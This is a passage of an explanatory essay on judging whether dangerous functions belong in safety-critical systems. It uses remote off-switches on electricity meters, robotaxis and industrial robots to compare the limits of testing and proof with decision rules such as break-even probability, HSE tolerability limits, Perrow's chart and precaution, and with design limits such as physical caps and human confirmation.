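Aviation has the best-known targets. Regulators require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the entire life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 100 million to a billion flights, which implies a limit of about 10⁻⁹ failures an hour. For less severe failures, the usual limits are 10⁻⁷ an hour for those classed as "hazardous" and 10⁻⁵ for those classed as "major". The last column of the table assumes a test fleet that runs for a total of 10,000 hours a day, such as 1,000 vehicles running 10 hours each.

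| Severity of the failure | Highest rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time the fleet needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | About 820 years |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | About 8 years |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 30 days |

Testing alone can therefore support a claim about major failures but not about catastrophic ones. The middle row may be feasible, but only if the system goes 8 years without any significant change, and few makers of connected products go that long without an update. Littlewood and Strigini note that trying to fix one fault can introduce another, and that a long run without trouble afterwards seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a fix.

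The tests also have to resemble real use. Testers must draw the inputs at random from the conditions the system will meet, reproduce its surroundings accurately and recognise every failure. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this very demanding even for a target as modest as one failure in a thousand.

Butler and Finelli at NASA reached the same conclusion in 1993. They considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

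They also examined a possible shortcut: recording how quickly a program improves as programmers remove its bugs, then projecting the trend forward. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first bug was removed to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of running. The remaining bugs are hard to find because they rarely cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

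According to Littlewood and Strigini, observers who know only that a system has run for *t* hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running for another *t* hours. They would therefore need to see it run for a billion hours without failing before giving it an even chance of running for a billion more.

### Using what engineers already know

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, because they have reviewed the design, analysed the code and seen how similar products behaved. Bayesian statistics lets them combine this knowledge with the test results. They start from a "prior", which gives a probability for each possible failure rate, and update it as the evidence comes in. But nobody can honestly state a complete prior, and when the tests show few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on which prior the analyst picked.

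Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a method called conservative Bayesian inference to get round this. The engineers state only what they can defend, such as "we are 90% confident that the rate is below ε". The method then searches all the priors that fit this statement for the one that gives the least favourable result. For a system that has run for T hours without failing, the engineers can claim that its rate is no higher than λ with a confidence of at least

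c = θ·exp(−εT) / [θ·exp(−εT) + (1 − θ)·exp(−λT)]

where θ is their confidence before testing. Suppose they are 90% confident that the system is a hundred times better than it needs to be. They then reach 95% after about 0.75/λ hours instead of 3/λ. For catastrophic failures, the fleet's 820 years shrink to a little over 200, which is a large saving but still far too long.

Testing becomes practical with a stronger prior and a shorter horizon. Bloomfield and Rushby start from 95% confidence that a system contains no faults. Each failure-free hour of testing then supports a prediction of about ten more. They add that if only a few copies of a new product are in use in the first year, confidence for 100,000 hours may be enough at first, rather than a billion. That takes 10,000 hours of testing, which the fleet in the table would complete in a day. Each year of safe operation then supports confidence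 in the next. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that early users bear more risk than later ones.

Nearly all of this depends on the 95% figure. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how much a development method's track record can contribute to that figure. If a method has succeeded in all *n* of its past uses, and observers had no prior view of it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Reaching 95% takes 18 successes in a row, and service experience must already have shown that each of those products met the same extreme target. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that intensive and expensive analyses claiming accidents are improbable enough "are so often wrong".

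Machine learning weakens the prior further. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that the software in self-driving cars cannot be expected to be free of faults, because it relies on imperfect learned components to do a complex task. Zhao and colleagues suggest resting the prior instead on a simple safety subsystem, such as one that only stops the car and uses no machine learning, which means the statistical argument also depends on an independent safeguard.

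Poor records can also make the calculation wrong. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides whether to let a car's planned manoeuvre go ahead. In one example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong: two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A log that records only "four failures" doesn't show how many were missed dangers. The paper shows that analysts who use such a log can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they are trying to be cautious.

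### Whether the demand is too strict

A strict requirement to demonstrate a failure rate would have kept computers out of aircraft controls. Littlewood and Strigini report that the aviation guidelines of their day set no numerical target for software errors, because no available method gave trustworthy numbers. Certifiers relied on good practice instead, and Bloomfield and Rushby think the safety record of commercial aircraft has justified confidence in that approach. But aircraft engineers understand their designs in great detail, and investigators look into every incident. A company that makes household meters or delivery robots cannot cite aviation's record as evidence for its own products unless it does the same work.

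In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop accepts that testing cannot demonstrate the failure rates that avionics needs, but questions whether the software has to be that reliable. In Bishop's model, which Bloomfield and Rushby summarise, operators find and repair faults as they appear. Under plausible assumptions, this greatly improves long-run safety, even if repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps operating in the meantime.

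This is a good argument for systems that fail one at a time, where the first failure is a small loss and a useful lesson. It is much weaker for a function whose first serious failure hits every unit at once. The utility would learn from a national blackout, but only after most of the damage had been done.

In the early 1990s, British nuclear regulators' draft guidance instead barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, whatever the evidence. Plant designers therefore had to make the plant safe enough even if the software failed that often, usually by adding separate safety mechanisms. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing systems in general so that their safety doesn't depend on a reliability figure nobody can demonstrate, and leaving a function out is the simplest way to do that.

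### What a proof can settle

A mathematical proof can cover all inputs at once, rather than one at a time as testing does. Engineers write down a property, such as "this program never reads memory it does not own", and prove that the code has it. Another program then checks each step of the proof.

Such proofs have traditionally been expensive. The one for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

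Proofs like this one can replace a good deal of testing, and they are strong evidence about the parts they cover. They also change the situation described in 1993 by Littlewood and Strigini, who wrote that proof might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems yet existed. Littlewood and Strigini worried that proofs can contain mistakes, a risk that machine checking has since greatly reduced. They also worried that the formal description a proof relies on may not match the real product and its surroundings, and better proof tools do not remove that risk.

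The description can be wrong because somebody specified the wrong behaviour. Koopman and Widen mention a driving system whose makers programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour, which is illegal and led to a recall. An attempt to prove that the software met its specification would have succeeded.

The other gap is perception, where proof works much less well than it does for decisions. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) analyses errors in a machine's picture of the world separately from decisions that would be wrong even if that picture were perfect. An engineer can prove that a car brakes whenever its software reports a pedestrian within a certain distance, but the proof does not help if the software mistakes the pedestrian for a cardboard box. Proving that the report is right would require a mathematical definition of what a pedestrian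 looks like to a camera, and nobody has one. The National Academies report makes the same point about defining when an image contains a car. It also describes an image classifier that distinguished bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background.

Meters rely very little on perception, so they are good candidates for proof. A manufacturer could prove that a meter opens its switch only when it receives a correctly signed command. This would rule out many bugs and forgeries. But in the attack on the head-end, the real head-end sends correctly signed commands, so 5 million homes would lose power even though every meter behaved exactly as proved.

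### When an attacker chooses the moment

Suppose the meters have been in service for ten years without an attack. By the 3/λ rule, that record supports only a rate below 0.3 attacks a year, which still allows a €2.4 billion blackout every three or four years. Supporting a rate below one attack a century would take 300 years without an attack.

Running 5 million meters for ten years gives the utility 50 million meter-years of evidence about faults that strike single meters, so it can estimate their rate very accurately. But the same head-end controls every meter, so for a mass switch-off the utility has only ten years of evidence from one system.

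Even the figure of 0.3 holds only if attacks arrive like random failures, at a constant rate that does not depend on what happened before. Real attacks do not follow this pattern, because attackers may spend the ten quiet years looking for a way in, or may already have one and be waiting for a frost or a war. The rate can also jump overnight if a former employee sells a password or a researcher publishes a flaw. Bloomfield and Rushby list security exposure among the things engineers must examine before assuming that the future will be like the past, and they apply this to the Bayesian methods as well as to plain testing.

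If an adversary can choose when to attack, it is safer to assume that the attack will come and ask whether it would succeed. Useful evidence would then show which logins and keys the attacker would need, whose cooperation they would need, and whether any obstacle would remain once the head-end was compromised. Hiring people to try to break in can reveal weaknesses, but their failure to find one is limited evidence of security, because a hostile state can keep trying for longer.

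With the current meters, the mass switch-off fails on every question. It is over in a minute, the safeguards depend on the head-end or on software the head-end can replace, ten years of records support almost no conclusions, and the attacker chooses the day. Unless a redesign changes those answers, the remaining issue is whether the damage is too great to accept, which depends partly on how useful the switch is.

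Disconnecting homes one at a time does damage that is much easier to manage, even though it uses the same switch. A household that loses power by mistake notices at once and can phone the utility. A technician can restore the supply without the head-end. Wrongful disconnections happen often enough for the utility to count them, and an attacker who has to visit each house gains little by choosing when to act. The dangerous function is therefore the ability to command every switch from one place.

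## Weighing the danger against the function's usefulness

The remote off-switch fails every test of manageability, but it saves the utility money every year. Whether the savings justify accepting €2.4 billion of possible damage depends partly on how large they are, which in turn depends on what the utility would do without the switch.

Without the switch, the utility would still disconnect people who do not pay, but it would have to send a technician. If the switch saves 100,000 visits a year at €60 each (both figures are invented), it is worth €6 million a year. A technician would prevent the same unpaid bills, so preventing them adds nothing to the switch's value. An analyst who compared the switch with doing nothing would count those bills and, if each disconnection prevented €500 of them, would value the switch at €50 million a year.

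The alternative also carries risks, since technicians have to drive to each home. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, put the risk of injury on British roads in the late 1990s at one for every 1,432,000 kilometres travelled. If each visit takes 20 kilometres of driving, the 100,000 visits would cause one or two injuries a year. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* values preventing a serious injury at £20,500 in 2003 prices, so these injuries add very little to the €6 million.

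For other functions, the risks of the alternative can matter most. Electricity kills about one person in a million each year, according to HSE, but it saves many more lives by powering lighting, heating and life-support machines. HSE limits how far a company has to trace such effects. A railway operator that raises its fares need not work out how many passengers will switch to driving, which is more dangerous, because the operator controls only one of the many things that affect their choice. HSE thinks the government could legitimately consider that question.

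### The break-even probability

Let B be the function's yearly benefit over the best alternative, L the loss from one disaster that dropping the function would prevent, and p the average number of such disasters a year. Keeping the function gains B a year and costs pL a year on average, so the two balance when pL = B. The break-even probability is therefore

p* = B / L

For the meters, p* is €6 million divided by €2.4 billion, which is 0.0025 a year, or one attack in 400 years. If the attacker also changes the keys and the loss is €30 billion, p* falls to one attack in 5,000 years.

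Ten years without an attack support only the claim that the rate is below 0.3 a year, which is 120 times the break-even rate of 0.0025. By the same rule, supporting a rate below break-even would take 1,200 years without an attack. The true rate may be far lower than 0.3, which is only the upper limit the record supports. The formula makes the decision easier because the utility can keep the switch without knowing the exact rate, as long as it has good grounds for believing that attacks come less than once in 400 years. If it expects one attack a century, it should drop the switch, since the average loss would be €24 million a year. An expected rate of one in a thousand years would reduce that loss to €2.4 million a year, low enough to justify keeping the switch.

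The answer is also fairly robust to errors in the other two figures. If the damage estimate is four times too high, p* rises to one attack in 100 years, and the evidence is still far from showing that attacks are rarer than that.

Using the wrong L is probably a more common mistake. Other commands can also open the switch, so deleting only the off command would give up the €6 million and prevent almost none of the loss. €2.4 billion is the right L only if the physical switch is also removed.

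### Putting deaths into the sum

The €2.4 billion leaves out deaths. To include them, HSE uses the "value of preventing a fatality", which is based on what people will pay for a small reduction in risk. A value of £1 million means that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their risk of death by one in 100,000. HSE's figure for 2003 was £1,336,800. *CBA to demonstrate ALARP update* (Goodfellow, 2025), a presentation for pipeline operators, puts it at about £2 million after inflation.

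Suppose the blackout kills 100 people. Valuing each life at £2 million adds only about a tenth to the loss and moves p* from one attack in 400 years to roughly one in 440. Many people would object that 100 deaths in one night should matter more than that. The calculation also treats them as no worse than one death a year for a century. Piccard (2011), reviewing Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, gives Perrow's example of 50 deaths. If they are spread across a state's roads over a holiday weekend, each victim's community survives, but if they all occur in a town of 100 people downwind of a nuclear accident, the community is devastated.

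The other decision rules differ from expected value mainly in how they treat such disasters and unknown probabilities.

### Britain's limits on tolerable risk

HSE sorts risks into three regions. It rules out "unacceptable" risks whatever their benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. People accept "tolerable" risks for their benefits, as long as those responsible keep the risks as low as reasonably practicable. "Broadly acceptable" risks are so small that regulators usually require no further measures.

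The upper limit of tolerability is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. A risk below one in a million a year is broadly acceptable for both groups.

The meters pass these tests. If 10 million people live in the 5 million homes, a blackout that causes 100 deaths kills one person in 100,000. Even at 0.3 attacks a year, each person's annual risk of death would be three in a million, far below the limit for the public.

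HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. By that standard, the mass switch-off would have to be more than twelve times rarer than the break-even rate. HSE derived the criterion from a study of industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames and warns that it applies directly only to major industrial installations. Using it for electricity meters is therefore only an analogy, but it shows that a danger can be tiny for each person and still be too great for a country.

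These limits require an estimate of frequency, which the utility lacks. HSE advises that when the likelihood is highly uncertain, the assessment should assume the event will happen and concentrate on its consequences. It also places an activity in the unacceptable region if its risks are so high and so hard to control that nobody could be confident any reasonable measure would work. This is close to the definition of unmanageable damage potential, though HSE says such activities are relatively rare.

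### Gross disproportion

For risks in the tolerable region, British law favours safety when weighing it against cost. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), the court held that an employer could refuse a safety measure only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk it removed. No fixed ratio defines "gross". HSE describes rules of thumb that nuclear inspectors took from a 1987 public inquiry: costs up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public, and ten times for high ones.

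HSE gives the example of a chemical plant that will run for 25 years, with a one in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Multiplying the value of preventing each casualty by that chance and by 25, then adding the results, gives a benefit of £9,283 for eliminating the explosion. If that benefit is multiplied by a factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to about £93,000, which is surprisingly little given the number of deaths.

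When this test is applied to the meters, removing the switch is the safety measure. It costs €6 million a year in lost savings and prevents an average loss of p × €2.4 billion a year. The utility may keep the switch only if €6 million is more than F × p × €2.4 billion, where F is the disproportion factor, so p must be below p*/F. A factor of 10 lowers the threshold from one attack in 400 years to one in 4,000.

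The calculation is still only as reliable as the estimate of p. If attacks could come anywhere from once in ten years to once in 10,000 years, removing the switch is worth anywhere from €240 million down to €240,000 a year. According to HSE's checklist, some inputs can be expected to vary by a factor of three or more, and a cost-benefit analysis cannot justify an intolerable risk.

A utility could not defend the switch by arguing that no attack has happened or that the company is short of money. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, says it counts a reasonably foreseeable risk even if the harm has never occurred, and does not consider whether a company can afford the remedy. HSE's guidelines for inspectors are under review, but HSE (2025) says it does not intend to change the principles behind its tolerability limits.

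### Perrow's chart

Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, proposed a rule that needs no exact probability. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems are bound to have serious accidents because they combine unexpected interactions between parts with failures that spread before anyone has time to understand them. Adding safety devices does not solve the problem, because the devices can fail too and cover only the failures somebody anticipated.

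He therefore judged technologies by their potential for catastrophe and by what it would cost to replace them. As Piccard describes the resulting chart, it has three groups:

- Perrow would abandon systems with high catastrophic potential and cheap alternatives, and he put nuclear power and nuclear weapons here.
- He would restrict systems that are somewhat less dangerous or harder to replace, such as some marine transport and DNA research.
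- He would tolerate and improve the rest, including chemical plants, air traffic control and mining.

On this chart, the off-switch falls among the systems to abandon because it could black out 5 million homes, while replacing it would cost €1.20 per home per year. The chart's two axes still apply to attacks, though an attack isn't an accident in Perrow's sense.

The chart depends heavily on where the analyst places each technology, and Perrow admitted that his own placements were impressionistic. A 1985 review in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*, also titled *Normal Accidents*, quotes his estimate that chemical accidents would normally kill hundreds of bystanders. A few months after the book appeared, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands.

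The chart can also make an alternative look safer than it is. Perrow counted the victims of accidents but not of ordinary pollution, an omission the 1985 review calls a serious weakness. If a country replaces a nuclear plant with a coal plant, it swaps a small chance of catastrophe for routine harm that doesn't appear on the chart.

*High reliability organizations* (2019) notes that Nancy Leveson, one of STPA's developers, studies the same features of complex systems as Perrow but is more confident that people can manage them. Perrow (2011) maintained his view after the Fukushima disaster, arguing that regulation and careful planning can never eliminate catastrophic accidents, so society has to ask whether some industrial systems should exist.

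### Precaution and its critics

The strong form of the precautionary principle holds that an activity should not go ahead while its possible harms are poorly understood. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, traces this form to the United Nations World Charter for Nature of 1982. The Wingspread Declaration of 1998, another example, called for precautions even where science has not fully established cause and effect.

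Sunstein (2005) argues in *Laws of Fear* that the strong precautionary principle is incoherent, because every option carries risks. If the possibility of harm is enough to rule something out, it rules out both including an off-switch, which could cause a blackout, and removing it, since a technician could die on the way to a disconnection. People who think the principle gives them a clear answer are usually looking at only one of the risks. Sunstein attributes this partly to "probability neglect", a tendency to react to how bad an outcome is and ignore how likely it is. Defenders of precaution reply that people misjudge probabilities in any case, and that a rule that leans towards safety can correct for this.

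Sunstein still supports some precaution, defending a narrow Anti-Catastrophe Principle for the most serious risks alongside close attention to costs and benefits. His reasoning draws on "maximin", the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Laws of Fear* treats maximin as particularly important when an outcome would be extremely bad and scientists cannot assign it a probability.

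The mass switch-off meets the second condition, because nobody can say how often a hostile state will attack. It is less clear whether the switch-off meets the first. A two-day blackout costs each household €480, which is painful but hardly catastrophic. A blackout that lasts for weeks in winter and kills people much more plausibly counts as a catastrophe.

Maximin's main flaw is that it doesn't account for how much people give up. Under maximin, a utility would drop the switch whether the switch saved €6 million or €1 billion a year, as long as the blackout remained the worst outcome. *Cost-Benefit Analysis Versus the Precautionary Principle*, a review essay on Sunstein's book, accepts much of his criticism of precaution but finds his own proposals deficient too, partly because they leave problems with cost-benefit analysis unsolved.

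The table shows each rule applied to the meters twice, the second time with the switch assumed to be worth €1 billion a year, perhaps because it lets the grid ration power fairly during shortages.

| Rule | Switch worth €6 million a year | Switch worth €1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Keep if attacks are rarer than 1 in 400 years | Keep if rarer than 1 in 2.4 years |
| Gross disproportion, factor of 10 | Keep if rarer than 1 in 4,000 years | Keep if rarer than 1 in 24 years |
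| HSE's limit for 50 or more deaths | Intolerable if more frequent than 1 in 5,000 years | The same |
| Perrow's chart | Abandon | Restrict or tolerate |
| Maximin, judged over one year | Drop | Drop |

Ten years without an attack support the claim that attacks happen less often than about once every three years. In the first column, that record is too weak to justify keeping the switch under any of the rules. In the second, expected value favours keeping it even on that record, but maximin and HSE's limit still do not justify it. The choice of rule therefore matters most when a function is both very dangerous and very useful.

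### When refusal costs lives

Some functions save lives, so leaving them out also causes deaths. *Book Review*, a LessWrong essay on the nuclear history *Safe Enough?*, opens with a remark by David Okrent, a former adviser on American reactor safety. He said that if you are not pursuing safety cost-effectively, "you're killing people". Money spent on preventing a very rare accident cannot be spent on preventing common ones, and a rejected technology cannot replace a more dangerous one.

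The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this argument to driverless cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). RAND argued that waiting until the cars were nearly perfect could lead to many deaths that cars merely safer than human drivers would have prevented.

The break-even formula works with lives as well as money. In a hypothetical country, driverless cars would cut road deaths from 3,000 a year to 2,700, but a faulty update sent to every car could kill 3,000 people in a day. B is 300 lives a year and L is 3,000 lives, so p* is one disaster in ten years. If such disasters happened once a century, they would kill an average of 30 people a year, and the cars would still save a net 270 lives a year. HSE's limit for multiple deaths would still rule out the cars, because once in 100 years is far more frequent than once in 5,000. A government that applied that limit mechanically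 would prevent the disasters but have an average of 270 more deaths a year overall.

This is the best argument against dropping dangerous functions, and there is no good general answer to it on precautionary grounds. But it depends on identifying the right function. In the example, the driving saves the 300 lives, while the danger comes from the ability to change every car at once. The country could keep the driving and separately assess how much benefit simultaneous updates add over slower ones. Their main benefit may be fixing an urgent security flaw before criminals can exploit it, which is valuable but worth far less than 300 lives a year.

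The argument also needs evidence that the function is safer than what it replaces. Koopman and Widen report that Waymo and Cruise, two robotaxi companies, relied mainly on the claim that their cars had a better overall safety record than human drivers.

### What a crash record can show

Suppose a driverless fleet has travelled 100 million kilometres. At HSE's rate for British roads in the late 1990s, ordinary traffic would have produced about 70 injuries over that distance. If the fleet produced 35, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, because random variation would rarely move the count by more than about 17. Injuries are common enough that a record of this size provides a lot of information about them.

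Finding a fair comparison is much harder. A robotaxi that drives on mapped city streets in good weather faces different dangers from the average car, and the average human driving record includes drunk drivers and old vehicles. Koopman and Widen give this difficulty as one of the main reasons not to rely on such comparisons alone.

Human-driven cars may also be the wrong comparison. If robotaxis attract people who would otherwise take a bus or train, they could be as safe as human drivers and still make travel more dangerous, because public transport is far safer than driving. Losing those passengers could also reduce funding for public transport.

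Distance travelled is very weak evidence about rare failures that affect the whole fleet, just as millions of meter-years are weak evidence about a mass switch-off. Counting updates is more informative. After 50 harmless updates, the rule of three (three divided by the number of trials) supports only the claim that fewer than 6% of updates are disastrous. At ten updates a year, that still allows a disaster every 20 months on average.

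Robotaxis have already had mild failures of this kind. Koopman and Widen describe several mass strandings, in which many vehicles stopped at once. In one case, the crowd at a concert elsewhere apparently caused the stranding by overloading the mobile phone network. They ask what would happen after an earthquake. Crash rates can't be used to predict that, because no robotaxi has yet driven under those conditions.

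### Who gains and who bears the danger

So far, the calculation has added everyone's gains and losses together, but the organisation that decides usually faces only some of them. In the two-day blackout, the 5 million homes would have used 2.5 gigawatts for 48 hours, or 120 million kilowatt-hours. At 20 cents each (another invented figure), the utility loses €24 million in sales. If it pays no compensation, its break-even attack rate is €6 million divided by €24 million, or one attack in four years. For the country as a whole, the rate is one in 400 years. A utility that looked only at its own accounts would accept a hundred times the risk of attack that its customers should.

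Some of the utility's benefit may be a loss to others. When a utility can move customers to prepayment without a court order, it saves money but the customers lose a protection, so society gains less than the utility does.

Perrow distinguished four groups of victims: a system's operators, people who use it or work near it, bystanders, and future generations. He argued that the later groups generally contain more people, who get less in return and know less about the risks. If the utility drops the switch, some of the danger moves to technicians, who are paid and trained for the work. If it keeps the switch, the danger falls on people such as a patient who depends on a breathing machine at home and may not know that the switch exists. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* requires companies to subtract any risk they transfer to other people from the benefit of a safety measure, so injuries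 to technicians count against dropping the switch.

An average can also hide a group that bears far more than its share of the danger. A city-wide safety figure for San Francisco, for example, would not show that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents the city's fire department reported took place around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with many emergency calls.

### If competitors keep the function

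A company that drops a function may lose customers to a competitor that keeps it. If an insulin pump maker removes radio control and 40% of its customers switch to a rival's radio-controlled pump, it has removed the danger for only the other 60%. It also loses 40% of its sales, which gives it a strong reason not to remove the function before its rivals do.

Perrow addressed this problem in the case of genetic engineering, where American investors warned that strict safety rules would hand the market to Japan. He replied that the public would get the same benefits whichever country's companies sold the products, so the lost profits were mostly a private matter. The 1985 review calls his treatment of economic consequences vague and superficial. His reply also doesn't help if the Japanese product is just as dangerous to Americans, because the American rules would then not reduce the danger.

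Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) conclude that companies and countries compete to build more capable AI, but that many of its risks to society can be addressed only by coalitions. HSE lists the need for a "level playing field" among the reasons to replace guidance with regulation. A ban that binds every competitor removes the competitive disadvantage of being the first to leave out a dangerous function.

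A company that has agreed to give up a function may bring it back because it is still profitable. Nine months after Bhopal, a similar but less toxic leak at Union Carbide's plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent some 135 people to hospital. Perrow recounts that the company promised to store only the small amounts of the gas that had leaked at Bhopal needed for production, but soon resumed storing it in bulk. In 2008, under a new owner, an explosion at the plant killed two workers and could have released 4,000 gallons of the gas.

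Electricity meters are an easier case because households usually cannot choose a different grid operator. An operator that leaves out the switch loses its €6 million a year, but it keeps its customers and can recover the money by charging each home an extra ten cents a month.

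## Choosing between removing a function and limiting it

A utility worried about its ability to disconnect homes remotely can limit that function instead of removing it. For example, it could let the head-end disconnect only a few homes an hour, or require a person to approve each disconnection. Limits like these can preserve most of a function's benefit, but they reduce the danger only if whatever enforces them still works when the function goes wrong.

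Suppose a delivery company wants its control centre to be able to steer its vans remotely. The table lists the company's options, from full removal to the lightest limit.

| Option | On the vans | What bounds the harm | What could defeat the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No function | No way to receive steering commands | Nothing in the van can carry out the command | Another function with the same effect |
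| Physical cap | Motor and gearing too weak to go faster than 30 km/h | The van's mass, force and speed | A steep hill, a heavier load, replacement parts |
| Cap on rate or number | The centre can steer only one van at a time | How many vans go wrong before someone steps in | Control of the counter, or slow detection |
| Restricted places or conditions | Remote steering works only inside the depot | Who and what is within reach | A van that misjudges where it is |
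| Human confirmation | Someone beside the van holds down a button | That person's judgement | Too little time, bad information, no power to refuse |

Options further down the table depend on more things continuing to work. The order is only a rule of thumb, because a rate cap in a sealed device can be stronger than a speed cap in software that anyone with the update key can rewrite.

### Physical caps

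A vehicle of mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy ½mv². Cutting its speed from 50 to 30 km/h leaves (30/50)², or 36%, of that energy, while halving its mass would leave 50%. Braking distance also falls to 36%, but the distance the vehicle covers before the brakes come on falls only to 60%.

A cap is most reliable when the hardware itself cannot exceed it. If only software holds the van to 30 km/h, one bad update can let it reach 50 again. Boeing used a different kind of cap on the 737 MAX. Its redesigned flight control function cannot push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up.

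The main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218-1:2025, gives manufacturers a reason to build physical caps. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) explains that the standard sorts robots into two classes. A robot is in Class I only if its moving parts weigh 10 kg or less, its tool point cannot move faster than 250 millimetres a second, and it cannot press with more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag. Every other robot is in Class II. The class depends on the most the arm could do without its safety functions, so a powerful robot that software limits to 250 millimetres a second is still in Class II.

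Ten kilograms moving at that speed has about 0.3 joules of kinetic energy, as much as an apple dropped from 30 centimetres. The force limit matters more when the arm traps a hand against a table, because the motor keeps pushing. Researchers at the University of Mainz found that 50 newtons was below the pain threshold for every part of the body they examined.

Manufacturers have much less to prove for a Class I robot than for a Class II robot. The safety functions of a Class II robot, such as its protective stop, must reach "performance level d", which generally requires either two channels that back each other up or a dangerous failure rate below about one per 2.3 million hours. Class I safety functions need only level b, which a single channel with no self-monitoring can reach.

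The classification covers the arm without its tool, and the tool can undo much of the benefit. A force of 50 newtons produces a pressure of 100 newtons per square centimetre on a blunt tip of 0.5 square centimetres, but 5,000 on a blade edge of 0.01 square centimetres. Ferraro and colleagues warn that a company using a Class I arm for high-risk work will need safety functions above level b, and that this may be hard to achieve. A stop that depends on both the arm's level b controls and better ones in the gripper generally still counts as level b. The simplest control designs cannot exceed level b, so the company may have to add a separate safety function outside the robot.

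### Caps on rate or number

Under a rate cap, the total harm is at most the number of units affected per hour, times the hours until someone stops the function, times the harm to each unit. A rate cap therefore works only if someone notices the problem and can stop the function.

Limiting what each command can do is not enough if commands can repeat. If an insulin pump delivers at most one unit of insulin per radio command, a transmitter that sends one command a minute could still make it deliver 60 units in an hour, more than many adults need in a day. The pump also needs a limit on the hourly total.

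A cap on disconnections across the whole fleet needs a device that every command passes through, because a single electricity meter cannot detect how many others have switched off. If that device is the head-end, an attacker who takes it over also controls the cap. Each meter could instead wait a random time before disconnecting, which needs no central counter. But spreading 5 million disconnections out at 1,000 an hour would require delays of up to 5,000 hours, or about seven months, which would make the switch almost useless for collecting debts.

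### Restricted places and conditions

Carmakers often restrict functions because of hazards that arise without a malfunction. For example, a working camera can mistake a shadow for a lorry. The current edition of the automotive standard for such hazards, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), attributes them to gaps in a function's specification or limits in its performance.

The text it replaced, ISO (2019), gives examples of "functional restriction". Lane keeping may steer less when it cannot detect the lane clearly. If low sun blinds the camera, the system may continue with radar and other sensors but with less authority over the car. If a snowstorm blinds every sensor, the system prompts the driver to take over. A restriction can also be a precondition, such as allowing automatic parking only when the boot is closed, in case something is sticking out of it. The 2019 list of measures does not include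 leaving a function out, although it is not meant to be exhaustive.

Designers can also limit how hard an automatic emergency brake can brake, so that a false alarm causes a milder rear-end collision, but this also weakens the brake in a real emergency. For lane-keeping systems, ISO suggests deciding how strong the steering may be by comparing an unwanted correction with a gust of crosswind, which drivers already cope with.

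Limiting a function tightly enough can remove the need for much of the later testing. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises a process in which engineers can set aside a kind of hazardous behaviour if every resulting hazard is either harmless or generally controllable by people. A lane-keeping system too weak to overpower any driver might pass this check, while a stronger one would need further analysis and road testing. Each restriction changes the specification, so engineers then repeat the process. This gives them a chance to find hazards that the restriction has created, such as a car that suddenly steers less halfway round a bend.

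Most of these restrictions fail if the car does not detect that conditions have changed. *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of crashes in which automated vehicles had 5.25 times the accident rate of human drivers at dawn and dusk. A carmaker could respond by using a clock to disable automated driving at those hours. Disabling it only in poor light would preserve more driving time, but might rely on the same cameras that poor light impairs. The cruder, clock-based restriction is probably better because it does not depend on those cameras.

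ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, so a restriction that satisfies the standard may still fail if an attacker resets the clock or sends the car a false position.

### Human confirmation

Human confirmation is the lightest limit because it does not cap the harm. It counts as a limit only if the person has enough time, accurate information and the authority to refuse.

Human confirmation often fails because the person has too little time. In cars with "level 3" automation, drivers may take their eyes off the road but must take over when the car asks. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) report in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* that many people doubt this works, because drivers may need more time to regain their bearings than the range of the car's sensors allows. Suppose the sensors have a range of 150 metres and the driver needs ten seconds. At 100 km/h the car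 covers that distance in 5.4 seconds, so the driver takes over too late. At 50 km/h it takes 10.8 seconds, which is just enough. A physical cap on speed can therefore make human confirmation work where it would otherwise fail.

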